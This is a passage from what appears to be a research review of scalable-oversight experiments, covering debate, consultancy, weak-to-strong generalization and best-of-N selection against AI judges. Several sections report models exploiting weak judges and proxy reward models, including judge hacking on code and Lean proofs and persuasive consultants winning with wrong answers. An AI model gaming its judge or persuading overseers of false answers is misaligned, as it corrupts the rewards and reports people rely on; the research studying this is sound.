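In *When Debate Fails*, a paper for a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models in prover-estimator debate with reinforcement learning, and they describe their work as the first full attempt. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions with known answers about passages of several thousand words. Each debate began with the claim that a particular option was correct. The prover and estimator both started as copies of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model with about a billion parameters, and were then trained separately. At the end of each debate, a stronger commercial model (GPT-5 mini or Gemini Flash 2.0) judged the final claim several times, and the majority verdict counted as the truth.

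Following the theory, the estimator learned faster than the prover. The estimator was updated after every round of debates, based on its *Brier score*, the squared difference between its probability and the true outcome (always answering 50% gives 0.25). The prover was updated every fifth round using GRPO, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's Brier score kept fluctuating, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly below zero, and its KL divergence, a measure of how far its behaviour had moved from the original model, was almost flat. Versions with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed the same pattern, and the largest needed four days and 200 gigabytes of graphics memory for 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the 3-billion version, the subclaims had little to do with the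 claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level although it had the passage.

Guan and Hou match these results to four assumptions of the theory that didn't hold. The estimator didn't become calibrated, the breakdowns weren't stable, the prover never approached a best response, and the verdicts at the bottom were noisy and only weakly related to correctness. They conclude that incentives that make honesty the best strategy in equilibrium aren't enough to make the game learnable by gradient descent, and that the failure is structural rather than a matter of scale.

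Their evidence supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. The smallest model had at most 100 rounds of debate, with one update every five rounds, so the prover received about 20 updates, each limited by the penalty. If the prover barely changed, it wasn't optimized against the overseer. The abstract describes agents that converge on degenerate strategies and exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the flat KL divergence suggests the prover didn't adapt at all, and elsewhere in the paper Guan and Hou say that a frozen prover would probably have behaved much the same.

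The estimator's failure is more informative. It had the passage and correct-or-incorrect labels for the subclaims, which is far more help than the protocol provides, but it still didn't learn to give sensible probabilities. However, a model of this size has trouble with long passages under any training method, and much of the noise came from subclaims that made little sense. Results from three model sizes up to 8 billion parameters, all with the same short training and shallow debates, can't show that the problem persists at a hundred times the scale. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' runs with a Gemini model and a critic show that larger models can learn in an adversarial setting, though their protocol is much simpler and has no tree of subclaims.

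The experiment also can't show whether the protocol solves obfuscation, the problem it was designed for. The debates were too shallow for obfuscation to arise, which Guan and Hou list as a limitation, and they had no way to measure obfuscation. They also don't report the policy's accuracy on held-out questions, or how it compares with the two baselines they describe, a single model that answers directly and an ordinary debate.

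The plan for further work is to start with claims that a program can check, so that the labels are reliable. The next step is to train the estimator alone until it is calibrated, before training the two models together. Debates with deep trees and deliberately hidden flaws would come last, once training is stable, so this work does not yet show whether a trained prover would still benefit from obfuscation.

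## One-off experiments on a model that is not learning

Guan and Hou's attempt to train a debate is unusual, because most experiments on scalable oversight leave the models unchanged and measure how often a judge reaches the right answer. How much we can learn about training from such a result depends on what the researchers kept fixed. They nearly always fix the policy, so the model gives the same answers however often the judge accepts them, and they often fix the judge too. The lack of an incentive is easier to overlook. A model that has only been prompted to argue for an answer has had no practice at convincing anyone and gets no reward for doing so.

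### People questioning an assistant

The 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues used two sets of multiple-choice questions. MMLU comes largely from practice exams, many in specialist subjects. QuALITY, which Guan and Hou later used, has questions about long passages. Participants had five minutes for each of these questions, which isn't long enough to read the passage.

| Share of answers that were right | MMLU | QuALITY |
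|---|---|---|
| One person alone | 57% | 49% |
| The assistant alone, with the best prompting method | 66% | 67% |
| One person with the assistant | 75% | 77% |
| Four assisted people voting, weighted by confidence | 78% | 86% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

The results come from four people per task and 100 questions per condition. Bowman and colleagues had removed a fifth person from each group who did far better unaided than the rest, and they acknowledge that this makes it harder to see cases where the assistant fails to help. They showed participants the correct answer after each question, so only the overseer could learn, whereas in a training run normally only the model does. The participants learned little, with accuracy rising by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves of the work. When the four votes together gave the highest possible confidence,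 the MMLU answer was still wrong 19% of the time.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, re-examined the transcripts and found a less encouraging explanation for the MMLU result. Assisted participants were less likely to be right when they had talked to the model for more than one turn. They may have answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. If a person and a model can answer different questions, they can do better together than either would alone, even if neither catches a mistake. This advantage shrinks as models become able to answer the questions the person can.

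Recchia and colleagues then ran two studies with questions on topics participants knew little about: contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. They told participants that the model was usually but not always right. It answered 75% of the questions correctly.

In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions after chatting with GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model. They were right 71% of the time and would have done better by always accepting the model's answer. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers, a kind of one-round debate. Reading the arguments made no significant difference overall, but in an exploratory analysis it helped on the questions the model got wrong.

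In the second experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and spent about 20 minutes checking it online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up. The group with suggestions scored 73% and the group without them 74%. Ten people with a search engine but no AI scored 73%, and two of those ten outscored all 106 freelancers. Domain experts thought that only about 40% of GPT-4's suggestions would help a non-expert.

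After their research, participants in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Some of this deference is sensible, since someone who can't tell good answers from bad ones should lean towards a source that is right three times in four. But an overseer who defers like this would reward most of a policy's errors. GPT-4 had not been rewarded for convincing these people, and a model trained on their approval would presumably be even better at it.

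### Debates before human judges

In 2023 the best evidence for debate came from experiments with human debaters. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people at New York University for *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, including 12 undergraduates on its debate team. Debaters read a science-fiction story from QuALITY, and the judge saw only their arguments and short verified quotations from the text. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy.

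Unlike most static studies, this one gave its debaters an incentive. Each debater's score was the logarithm of the judge's final probability for their answer, and a leaderboard ranked the debaters by average score. They argued for months and saw the right answer after every session, so they had some chance to learn what worked on judges. Still, the pressure came from a ranking over a few hundred sessions, whereas a training run may reward a policy many thousands of times.

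When GPT-4 took the debaters' places, debate's advantage over consultancy vanished, with judges right 78% of the time after debates and 80% after consultancies. When GPT-4 argued for a wrong answer as a consultant, judges caught it 87% of the time, but they caught dishonest human consultants only 60% of the time. Michael and colleagues conclude that as debaters become more skilled, debate gets better as a form of oversight and consultancy gets worse. If training makes models better at arguing, it should have the same effects. The evidence for this is thin, because the figures for GPT-4 don't differ significantly from those for people, and the consultancy and GPT-4 conditions started only in the last months of data collection.

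They also raise the most serious doubt about their own result. A dishonest strategy that defeats debate may exist, and their debaters may not have found it. Reading the transcripts can't settle this, because someone would have to think of the missing strategy first. They write that settling it requires putting more optimization pressure on the debaters, which may be practical only with AI systems that debate well.

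Their judges knew nothing about the stories beforehand and had no opinion to defend. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested judges who had prior beliefs, using factual claims about COVID-19 and AI debaters. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. Debate therefore helped people with prior beliefs, but the debaters did not learn from the results, just as GPT-4 did not in the earlier study.

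### Letting the model choose its side

Kenton and colleagues replaced the human judges with language models in 2024, which let them run nine tasks with 128 questions each. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of equal or lesser ability judged. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but they point out that consultancy is a weak baseline, because the consultant is wrong half the time by design. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the judge couldn't see the source text, though a judge that could read the text did better still. On mathematics, coding, logic and general knowledge, where nothing was hidden from the judge, debate helped a little or not at all.

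Their tests in which the model chooses its side are more relevant to training. Gemini chose the right answer on 88% of the questions with a source text, 84% of the text-only questions without one and 71% of those with images. In open consultancy, the judge was about equally convinced by Gemini's right and wrong answers. In the earlier formula, $t$ and $f$ were nearly equal, so training on the judge's approval would have taught the model almost nothing about correctness. In open debate, the judge also rejected some right answers, but it was much better at noticing wrong ones.

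On the tasks with a source text, the judge was more accurate under open consultancy than under open debate, because it mostly believed a model that was right 88% of the time. A developer choosing between the protocols by judge accuracy would therefore have picked the one that gave the less useful reward.

No model in these tests chose its answer strategically. Kenton and colleagues reused transcripts from the assigned debates, keeping those in which Gemini had been assigned the answer it gave when asked directly. Its wrong choices were therefore honest mistakes, probably on harder questions. A policy trained on the judge's approval might instead choose whichever answer the judge was most likely to accept. Fabien Roger introduced the term open consultancy in 2024 for a training procedure that rewards the model according to how strongly the evaluator believes its chosen answer. Recchia and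 colleagues note that Roger considered this training necessary for a strong baseline, and that both their own study and Kenton's leave it out.

### When a critic helps a weaker judge

Much stronger models have since given clearer results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model proposed a solution to a problem, and a second copy of the model acted as a critic, free to agree or disagree. A weaker model from the same family then judged whether the solution was correct. The problems were competitive programming tasks and ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, in which a solver infers a rule from a few coloured grids. A program could check every answer. A later write-up, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), added three model pairings on mathematics.

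They score the judge by *macro-F1*. Take the answers that the judge calls correct. Precision, $P$, is the share of them that really are correct, and recall, $R$, is the share of all correct answers that the judge calls correct. The F1 score combines the two, and macro-F1 averages the F1 score for correct answers with the one for incorrect answers:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad \text{macro-}F_1 = \frac{F_1^{\text{correct}} + F_1^{\text{incorrect}}}{2}.$$

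Macro-F1 gives a low score to a judge that approves every answer. If a model is right 60.8% of the time, a judge that always agrees with it is 60.8% accurate. Its F1 score is 0.756 on the correct answers and zero on the incorrect ones, so its macro-F1, the average of the two, is 0.378.

| Task | Debater and judge | Answer only | Answer and its defence | Answer and critic's opening | Full debate |
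|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
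| Maths | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

In the later write-up, Elasky and colleagues compare full debate with consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own answer, and report gains on five of the eight pairings. In one of those five, debate only undid the damage done by the proposer's defence, because the gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 on mathematics after a debate and 0.750 when it saw the answer with no arguments. In the other four, the critic gave the judge something it lacked. The defence lowered the judge's score on all three mathematics pairings, although nobody had trained the proposer to be persuasive.

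The gains on those four can be large. Gemini 3 Flash solves only 12.5% of the puzzles itself, but with a critic's help it judged Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions with a macro-F1 of 0.906. On the code pairing, a simpler prompt cut the gain from 14 points to about 7.

Elasky and colleagues explain the pattern with two conditions. The critic must tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can from the answer alone, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. On the code and puzzle pairings that gained, the judge did its own checking in 78% to 100% of the correct verdicts they reviewed. On code, the gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of the reviewed correct verdicts without a critic but only 16% to 31% with one, perhaps because it relied on the critic's opinion. Both conditions held on the three pairings that gained and failed on the two that didn't, so the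 data can't separate their effects, and the paper calls its rule a hypothesis.

The later write-up weakens the second condition. The stronger Qwen judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Questions that fool the critic are probably harder, which explains some of the drop, but Elasky and colleagues now suspect that the judge mostly rubber-stamps the critic. The high checking rates don't contradict this, because they cover only verdicts that turned out to be correct. If the judge mainly follows the critic, training against the pair amounts to training against a better frozen judge, and the policy would be rewarded for whatever the critic misses.

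A commenter on the write-up objected that F1 favours judges that answer yes and no about equally often, so debate might look better merely because it makes the judge less agreeable. Elasky and colleagues replied with a second measure, Youden's J, which is $t - f$ in the earlier notation. It is zero for any judge that guesses, however often it answers yes. When the judge's verdict is the reward, J is also the average reward for a right answer minus that for a wrong one, so it suits the question of training better than macro-F1 does. Debate's advantage over consultancy remained significant on all five pairings. Plain accuracy rose by 10.8 points for the Gemini pair, but by only 2.5 for the stronger Qwen pair on mathematics.

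Most of the improvement came from judges accepting fewer wrong answers. The paper reports that false positives fell by 7.3 to 10.0 points, which fits its accuracy figures only if those points are a share of all verdicts. As a share of wrong answers, the fall must be between 20 and 30 points. Accepting wrong answers is the error that matters most for training, but the experiment measured it on mistakes that the proposer made without trying to fool anyone.

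The same commenter thought the set-up was more like a grader with extra scaffolding than a debate, since the critic may agree and neither side is trying to win. Elasky and colleagues accept that it isn't adversarial. They treat the value of debate during training as out of scope and call the effect of optimization pressure an open question.

Rebuttals added almost nothing, since full debate gave nearly the same verdicts as the critic's opening statement alone. This makes the shorter version attractive for labelling answers. But in the theory of debate, the prospect of a rebuttal is supposed to deter debaters from making claims their opponents can refute. A one-off test can't detect this effect, because a model that isn't learning doesn't change its behaviour after being caught.

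### Learning from a weak supervisor's fixed labels

One line of work does train the strong model while avoiding most of the pressure. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, a project at OpenAI, first trained a small model on correct labels for a task. That model then labelled new examples, mistakes included, and they trained a much larger model on those labels. For comparison they trained the larger model on correct labels as well, which gives a ceiling. Their measure is the *performance gap recovered*:

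$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}.$$

A student that reaches 75% accuracy has recovered half the gap between a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling of 90%. GPT-4 recovered about half the gap on language tasks when its supervisor was at the level of GPT-2, a model from 2019. Adding a term to the training objective that encouraged GPT-4 to be confident in its own predictions raised the share recovered to nearly 80%. Burns and colleagues think weak supervision works because the student has already learned much of what the task requires, so the weak labels only have to specify the task.

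The student learns from a fixed set of examples that the supervisor labels before training begins. The supervisor never sees or rewards what the student writes, so the student can copy errors in the data but can't try new answers to find out which ones the supervisor accepts. If the supervisor would accept a lone opening brace as the answer to a math problem, that flaw does no harm here unless the dataset contains such an answer.

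A student model may also copy its supervisor's mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and concludes that training the student too long will make it overfit those mistakes. Burns and colleagues expect copying to be a bigger problem with human supervisors, because a future model will probably understand how people judge things, while GPT-4 may not have understood a small model's judgments as well.

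Results were worst on reward modelling, where the student learns to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Burns and colleagues hope to eventually build reward models that are better than their human supervisors and use them to train stronger systems. A policy would then be optimizing against the student, which would create the pressure that their experiment leaves out.

### Static tests as a first hurdle

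Kenton and colleagues argue for static tests because it is sensible to find out how a protocol behaves with fixed models before training on it. With AI judges such tests are fairly cheap, and they let researchers compare several protocols directly on the same answers. When a training run fails, as Guan and Hou's did, it can be hard to tell whether the cause was the judge, the model's size or too few updates. Static tests also match one real use of oversight. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that once a model is deployed, the overseer is often a person deciding whether to accept its answer, as in a consultancy.

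The strongest argument for one-off experiments is that they set a minimum standard. A judge that accepts right and wrong answers equally often before any training isn't worth training against. Open consultancy came close to failing this test in 2024. Elasky and colleagues suggest a similar audit before using debate to supply rewards. It requires only a set of answers of known quality and a check on whether the critic beats the judge.

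The main objection, which also arose with the theory of debate, is that untrained debaters may be poor at lying or at exposing lies, so a one-off test can overstate or understate how well debate works. Kenton and colleagues point out that RLHF had trained their debaters for honesty, among other qualities, which may have handicapped the dishonest side. They also suspect that fine-tuning had prepared their judges to answer questions rather than judge debates, which would make debate look worse than it is. A developer who had tested debate only with GPT-4 in 2023 would have dropped it and missed the ten-point advantage that skilled human debaters gave it.

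The low bar is therefore a fair requirement for protocols in which a fixed judge faces a single model, since nothing in them would make the judge better informed during training. It is less fair for debate, where training the opponent is supposed to improve the information that reaches the judge.

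## Experiments that select the most convincing answers

One-off experiments leave out the incentive to please the judge. The easiest way to restore some of it is best-of-N, which generates several answers and keeps the one the judge rates highest. It doesn't require access to a model's weights, so researchers can use it on commercial models they can't train.

### How selection applies pressure

Selecting the answer that the judge scores highest leaves the model unchanged but changes how likely each answer is. If a share $u$ of the model's answers to a question score below a given answer, keeping the best of $N$ samples multiplies that answer's probability by $N u^{N-1}$. With 16 samples, the top answer becomes 16 times as likely, and the median answer becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

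KL divergence, which Guan and Hou used to check whether their prover had moved, measures the total change. If the judge gives no two replies the same score, it comes to

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

whatever the question and whoever the judge. That is about 1.8 for 16 samples, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000. Pressure grows only with the logarithm of the number of samples, so strong pressure gets expensive.

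### Optimizing against a gold reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first careful measurements of what this pressure does. Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. Finally, they optimized a policy against each proxy, by best-of-N and by reinforcement learning. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy's score kept rising.

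With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$ as the distance from the original policy, these curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ describes how fast the gold score improves at the start, and $\beta$ describes how quickly the proxy's errors outweigh that improvement. Each method has its own values. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-N, the best of 16 samples has a gold score of 0.99, the best of 1,000 scores 1.25 (almost exactly the peak), and the best of 60,000 falls back to 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula when they had data only up to 1,000 samples, and it predicted the results well when they extended the experiment to 60,000.

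Reinforcement learning needs much more KL than best-of-N, both to raise the gold score and to lower it. Some of that KL comes from changes in behaviour that don't affect the reward, so Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare the two methods. The methods look much more alike when the gold score is plotted against the proxy's score, although reinforcement learning starts with a wider gap between the two scores and peaks at a higher gold score. This similarity is the main reason for using selection, which takes less compute, as a stand-in for training.

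One example from Gao and colleagues is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, a small proxy picked "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 100 samples, the proxy picked a reply about tornadoes, which it scored much higher but the gold model scored at −0.34. With 30,000, it picked a reply about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, above the sponge. Gao and colleagues point out that single questions don't follow the average trend, but this example also shows that the gold model can be wrong. They say the main thing their set-up leaves out is the gap between labels and what people really want.

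Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$, so they remained more reliable under optimization. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters exploited its proxy no more than one with 1.2 billion, although two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues attributed $\beta$ mostly to extremal errors, which appear when optimization produces unusual outputs. They expected no adversarial errors, because their GPT-3-family models were too weak to game a measure on purpose. They warned that the curves might no longer hold once models could do so.

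They also used the formula to predict the effect of fresh labels. If a developer divides a training run into $k$ equal stages and trains a new reward model for each, the final gold score should rise by $\beta d \log k$, but the errors that lower $\alpha$ would remain. They did not test this prediction.

Gao and colleagues varied the amount of preference data as well, but they found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, every possible response has a hidden quality drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the developer has $M$ comparisons between pairs of responses. The data reveal nothing about responses that they don't include, so the policy can do no better than find the best response among those they do. The best of many draws from a normal distribution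 lies only a little above the best of a few. If $K$ is the limit on KL and $p$ is the share of all responses that suit a given prompt, the gain over the original policy is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data by only about 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction over that range, with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion and up to 8,192 samples per prompt. The peak gold score grew with $\sqrt{\log M}$, which fitted the data far better than $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. For the smallest proxy, the data can't distinguish $\sqrt{\log M}$ from $\log M$. The theory implies that the number of samples a developer can safely select from grows roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons, though the benefit of more samples grows very slowly. Their second optimization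 method also only reweights existing samples, and they leave real policy training and human preferences to future work.

### Debaters chosen for persuasiveness

A reward model scores answers without help. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) studied how the same kind of pressure affects a judge who hears a debate. They used the hard questions from QuALITY, in debates of three rounds and at most 900 words in total. As in Michael and colleagues' study, the judge hadn't read the story but could see verified quotations from it.

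To make a debater more persuasive, Khan and colleagues sampled several arguments and had GPT-4-Turbo pick the one most likely to persuade a judge. GPT-4-Turbo couldn't see the story, and it was also the main judge, so this selection came close to optimizing against the judge. Some debaters also revised their arguments after reading critiques, which helped less than selection.

They rated 20 debaters, built from four models, with the Elo system from chess. If two debaters have ratings $E_1$ and $E_2$, the first should win a share

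$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_2 - E_1)/400}}$$

of their debates, so a lead of 100 points means winning 64% of them. Each debater played only four matches, because pairing every debater with every other would have taken too many. Within a match, the two debaters argued each question twice and swapped answers, since one answer is often easier to defend. The ratings depend only on whom the judge believed, so a developer could calculate them for questions that nobody can check.

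Khan and colleagues then used the answer key to rate each debater separately when arguing for right and wrong answers. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage grew with their overall rating. When copies of the same debater argued against each other, the judge was more accurate with better debaters. In consultancy, however, consultants arguing for wrong answers gained more from stronger selection than those arguing for right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. The table gives judge accuracy with GPT-4-Turbo as the debater or consultant and 16 samples per argument.

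| | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No help | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The rise under debate comes partly from comparing weak models with strong ones. Khan and colleagues found that the underlying model affected persuasiveness more than selection did. A stronger model may argue more truthfully because it understands the story better, and selecting more strictly from a weaker model's arguments wouldn't reproduce that.

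The fall in judge accuracy under consultancy depends on a gullible judge. In *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Michael says that the AI judge accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. Consultants argued for the wrong answer half the time, so even if the judge rejected only wrong answers, it could be right at most 60% of the time. Its accuracy therefore had little room to fall.

It is also unclear whether debate itself caused the rise in judge accuracy. In preliminary experiments that varied debaters' skill partly through best-of-N, NYU's Alignment Research Group found that a fixed judge became more accurate as debaters improved, but it found the same rise in baselines without debate's distinctive features. However, when Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained their debaters for *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), they found a rise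 for debate and none for consultancy.

More recent work on people talking to a single AI persuader fits the consultancy result. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that language models were as persuasive for false claims as for true ones when the listener wasn't confident. Arguing for the truth gave models a smaller advantage than it gave human persuaders, and that advantage might shrink further as models become more persuasive.

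In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the researchers assigned the answers, so a debater could become more persuasive but couldn't choose which answer to defend. The results therefore show how accurate the judges were, but not whether a policy trained to win would choose the correct answer.

### Selecting solutions, critiques and rebuttals

In 2026, the scalable oversight team at the research group Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N to measure policy accuracy instead. The team chose 28 questions with answers that a program can check: competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench, coloured-grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, and theorems from miniF2F to prove in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the solutions and all the arguments. The judge, the much weaker Qwen3.6-35B, answered only "yes" or "no" to whether a solution was correct. The judge's score was the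 probability it gave to "yes" divided by the total probability it gave to "yes" and "no".

For each question the team built a tree.

1. Sonnet writes 50 solutions.
2. It writes 50 critiques of each solution, under a prompt that forbids it to concede that the solution is right.
3. It writes 20 rebuttals to each critique, defending the solution under a similar prompt.
4. The judge scores every branch.
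5. Working backwards, the procedure favours the rebuttals that help the solution most, then the critiques that hurt it most, and finally the solutions that come out best.

This takes about 52,500 calls to Sonnet per question, at a cost of about $500. Once the tree exists, the team can calculate the effect of any amount of pressure on any player without sampling again. If a solution ranks $r$th from the bottom among the 50, the best of $n$ draws will be that solution with probability

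$$\left(\frac{r}{50}\right)^n - \left(\frac{r-1}{50}\right)^n.$$

With 10 draws, the top solution's chance rises from 2% to 18%. Policy accuracy is then the probability that the selected solution is correct.

The team first selected the solutions that the judge found most convincing, without any debate. On the programming problems, as selection pressure increased, the judge's approval of the selected solutions rose while fewer of them were correct. The team reports judge hacking on the Lean proofs too. On the puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 points, so selecting against a weak judge doesn't always lower accuracy, even without a critic.

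Adding a critic lowered the judge's approval and raised accuracy on the programming problems and Lean proofs. Adding a rebuttal raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles but lowered it on the Lean proofs, where the judge became much more likely to accept solutions. A likely reason is that the judge can't run Lean, and the rebuttal prompt told Sonnet to defend its proof whether or not the proof was correct.

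The critiques might have helped only because they used more computation. To check this, the team let Sonnet think longer about its solutions, up to the length of the longest debate. Debate still did better on the programming problems and the puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on Lean.

Optimizing the critic by choosing the most damaging of ten critiques made no detectable difference to accuracy compared with using an ordinary critique from the same prompt, and the same was true of rebuttals. The results were similar with other debaters and judges, and with 30 randomly selected questions that Sonnet sometimes got right. The method couldn't have detected a small benefit, because stronger selection puts most of the weight on a few critiques, which makes the estimates noisier.

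A follow-up analysis posted with the results explains part of this. The original comparison had already averaged the ordinary critic's score over all 50 critiques of a solution. The follow-up measured the benefit of averaging separately from the benefit of choosing the harshest critique. Averaging helped a lot, while choosing the harshest did almost nothing except on the programming problems with rebuttals. In training, a developer would normally generate only one or a few critiques per answer, and so would get much less of the benefit of averaging.

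One of the transcripts also shows that a critic can persuade the judge with a wrong calculation. A programming problem asked for the average length of a random walk that visits every point of a star-shaped network, and Sonnet had guessed a formula that matched the sample answer. For a centre with two neighbours, the formula gives 6, but the true answer is 5, since the walk takes one step to reach the first neighbour and then four more on average to reach the other. One critique tried this case but wrongly calculated the true answer as 6, and the judge stayed 59% sure that the solution was correct. A stronger critique calculated it as 4 and presented the case as a counterexample, and the judge's score fell to zero. The judge was right to reject the formula, but if its score were the reward, this critique would have received as much as one with the correct calculation.

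The team claims that success under selection is necessary but not sufficient for reinforcement learning to work with a given protocol and domain. One objection is that best-of-N uses about as many samples as a single training step, while training takes many steps. They reply that a training step affects answers through a tiny change in the weights, whereas selection directly shows which answers get the highest reward. In their experiments, selection moved the judge's approval by more than 20 points, and ten samples were enough to produce judge hacking in some settings. Based on Gao and colleagues' comparison of the two methods, they expect the relation between accuracy and approval to carry over to training better than the level of accuracy does. They acknowledge that this is less certain with two players.

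The experiments also differed from a real training run in other ways. The debaters couldn't reason before writing, so critics sometimes listed several false flaws before reaching a real one, which made the judge suspicious. The judge answered in a single word because selection needs finely graded scores. A judge that reasoned and gave a verdict five times would give many solutions the same score, five out of five. The team tried a reasoning judge on the programming problems, with eight verdicts per transcript. Accuracy improved when there was no critic but otherwise hardly changed.

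### An image judge that sees four cells

Selection from language models is never exact, because nobody can list all the arguments a model might make. Irving and colleagues' 2018 pixel experiment is small enough to avoid this problem, and researchers rebuilt it in 2026 to compare debate with consultancy. They divided each picture into 36 cells and showed the judge, a small neural network, only four. An agent that sees the whole picture names one of ten classes, such as a digit or a type of clothing. In consultancy, the agent chooses all four cells. In debate, an opponent chooses two of them and tries to lower the judge's confidence in the agent's class. There are 58,905 ways to choose four cells from 36, so a program can compute the exact best play for both sides.

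The researchers varied the agent's strength with a *quantilizer*, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a safer alternative to always taking the highest-scoring option. A quantilizer starts from a trusted way of choosing at random, ranks the options by score, and chooses at random from the top share $q$ of them. With $q = 1$ it behaves like the trusted choice, and as $q$ shrinks it approaches always taking the top option. It never makes any option more than $1/q$ times as likely as the trusted choice does, so on average it does at most $1/q$ times as much harm.

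Here only the four cells were drawn at random, with every set of four equally likely. Even the weakest agent named the class that the judge rated highest on average over all 58,905 views of the picture. It therefore did much better than the judge does with a single random view, just as a vote among many people can be better than one person's guess.

In the first experiments, the researchers trained the judge on random cells and then froze it. They used three image collections, each in its original form and in a "whitened" form that removes simple statistical clues to the class. The first column of the table gives the judge's accuracy on four random cells. The others give policy accuracy, which is how often the agent names the correct class.

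| Images | Judge, random cells | Weakest agent | Strongest consultant | Strongest debater |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 60.6% | 93.5% | 90.4% | 95.3% |
| Digits, whitened | 58.0% | 94.7% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Clothing | 66.7% | 79.4% | 72.6% | 79.6% |
| Clothing, whitened | 55.6% | 72.5% | 50.6% | 73.6% |
| Photographs | 39.3% | 49.1% | 40.9% | 47.8% |
| Photographs, whitened | 31.0% | 44.4% | 31.5% | 40.3% |

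Policy accuracy fell by 3.1 to 22.8 points between consultancy's weakest and strongest settings. Under debate it stayed roughly flat, ending between 4.0 points below and 1.8 points above where it started. The opponent limited the losses but added little accuracy, since debate at its best strength never beat the weakest agent by more than 2.9 points.

The judge's accuracy would have given a misleading picture of consultancy. On five of the six sets of images, the judge's accuracy rose with the agent's strength until the agent was 78% to 95% of the way to full strength, then fell. Over most of the range of strengths, the consultant chose more informative cells and the judge became more accurate, while the consultant's own answers got worse. A stronger opponent made the agent's answers slightly more accurate but the judge less accurate, because the opponent's cells were harder to interpret.

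In the second set of experiments, the judge learned during the game. At each step, the agent and its opponent looked for the best play against the current judge, which then made one learning update towards the correct answer for the picture. When the judge could also see the agent's class, consultancy on the digits reached 94.4%, and debates in which each side revealed two cells at once reached 93.3% to 94.1%, depending on the scoring rule. On the whitened clothing images, consultancy reached 75.5% and debate 75.3% to 76.1%. Debates in which the players alternated single cells did worse, and the researchers found no clear explanation for this. No version of debate beat consultancy by a meaningful margin.

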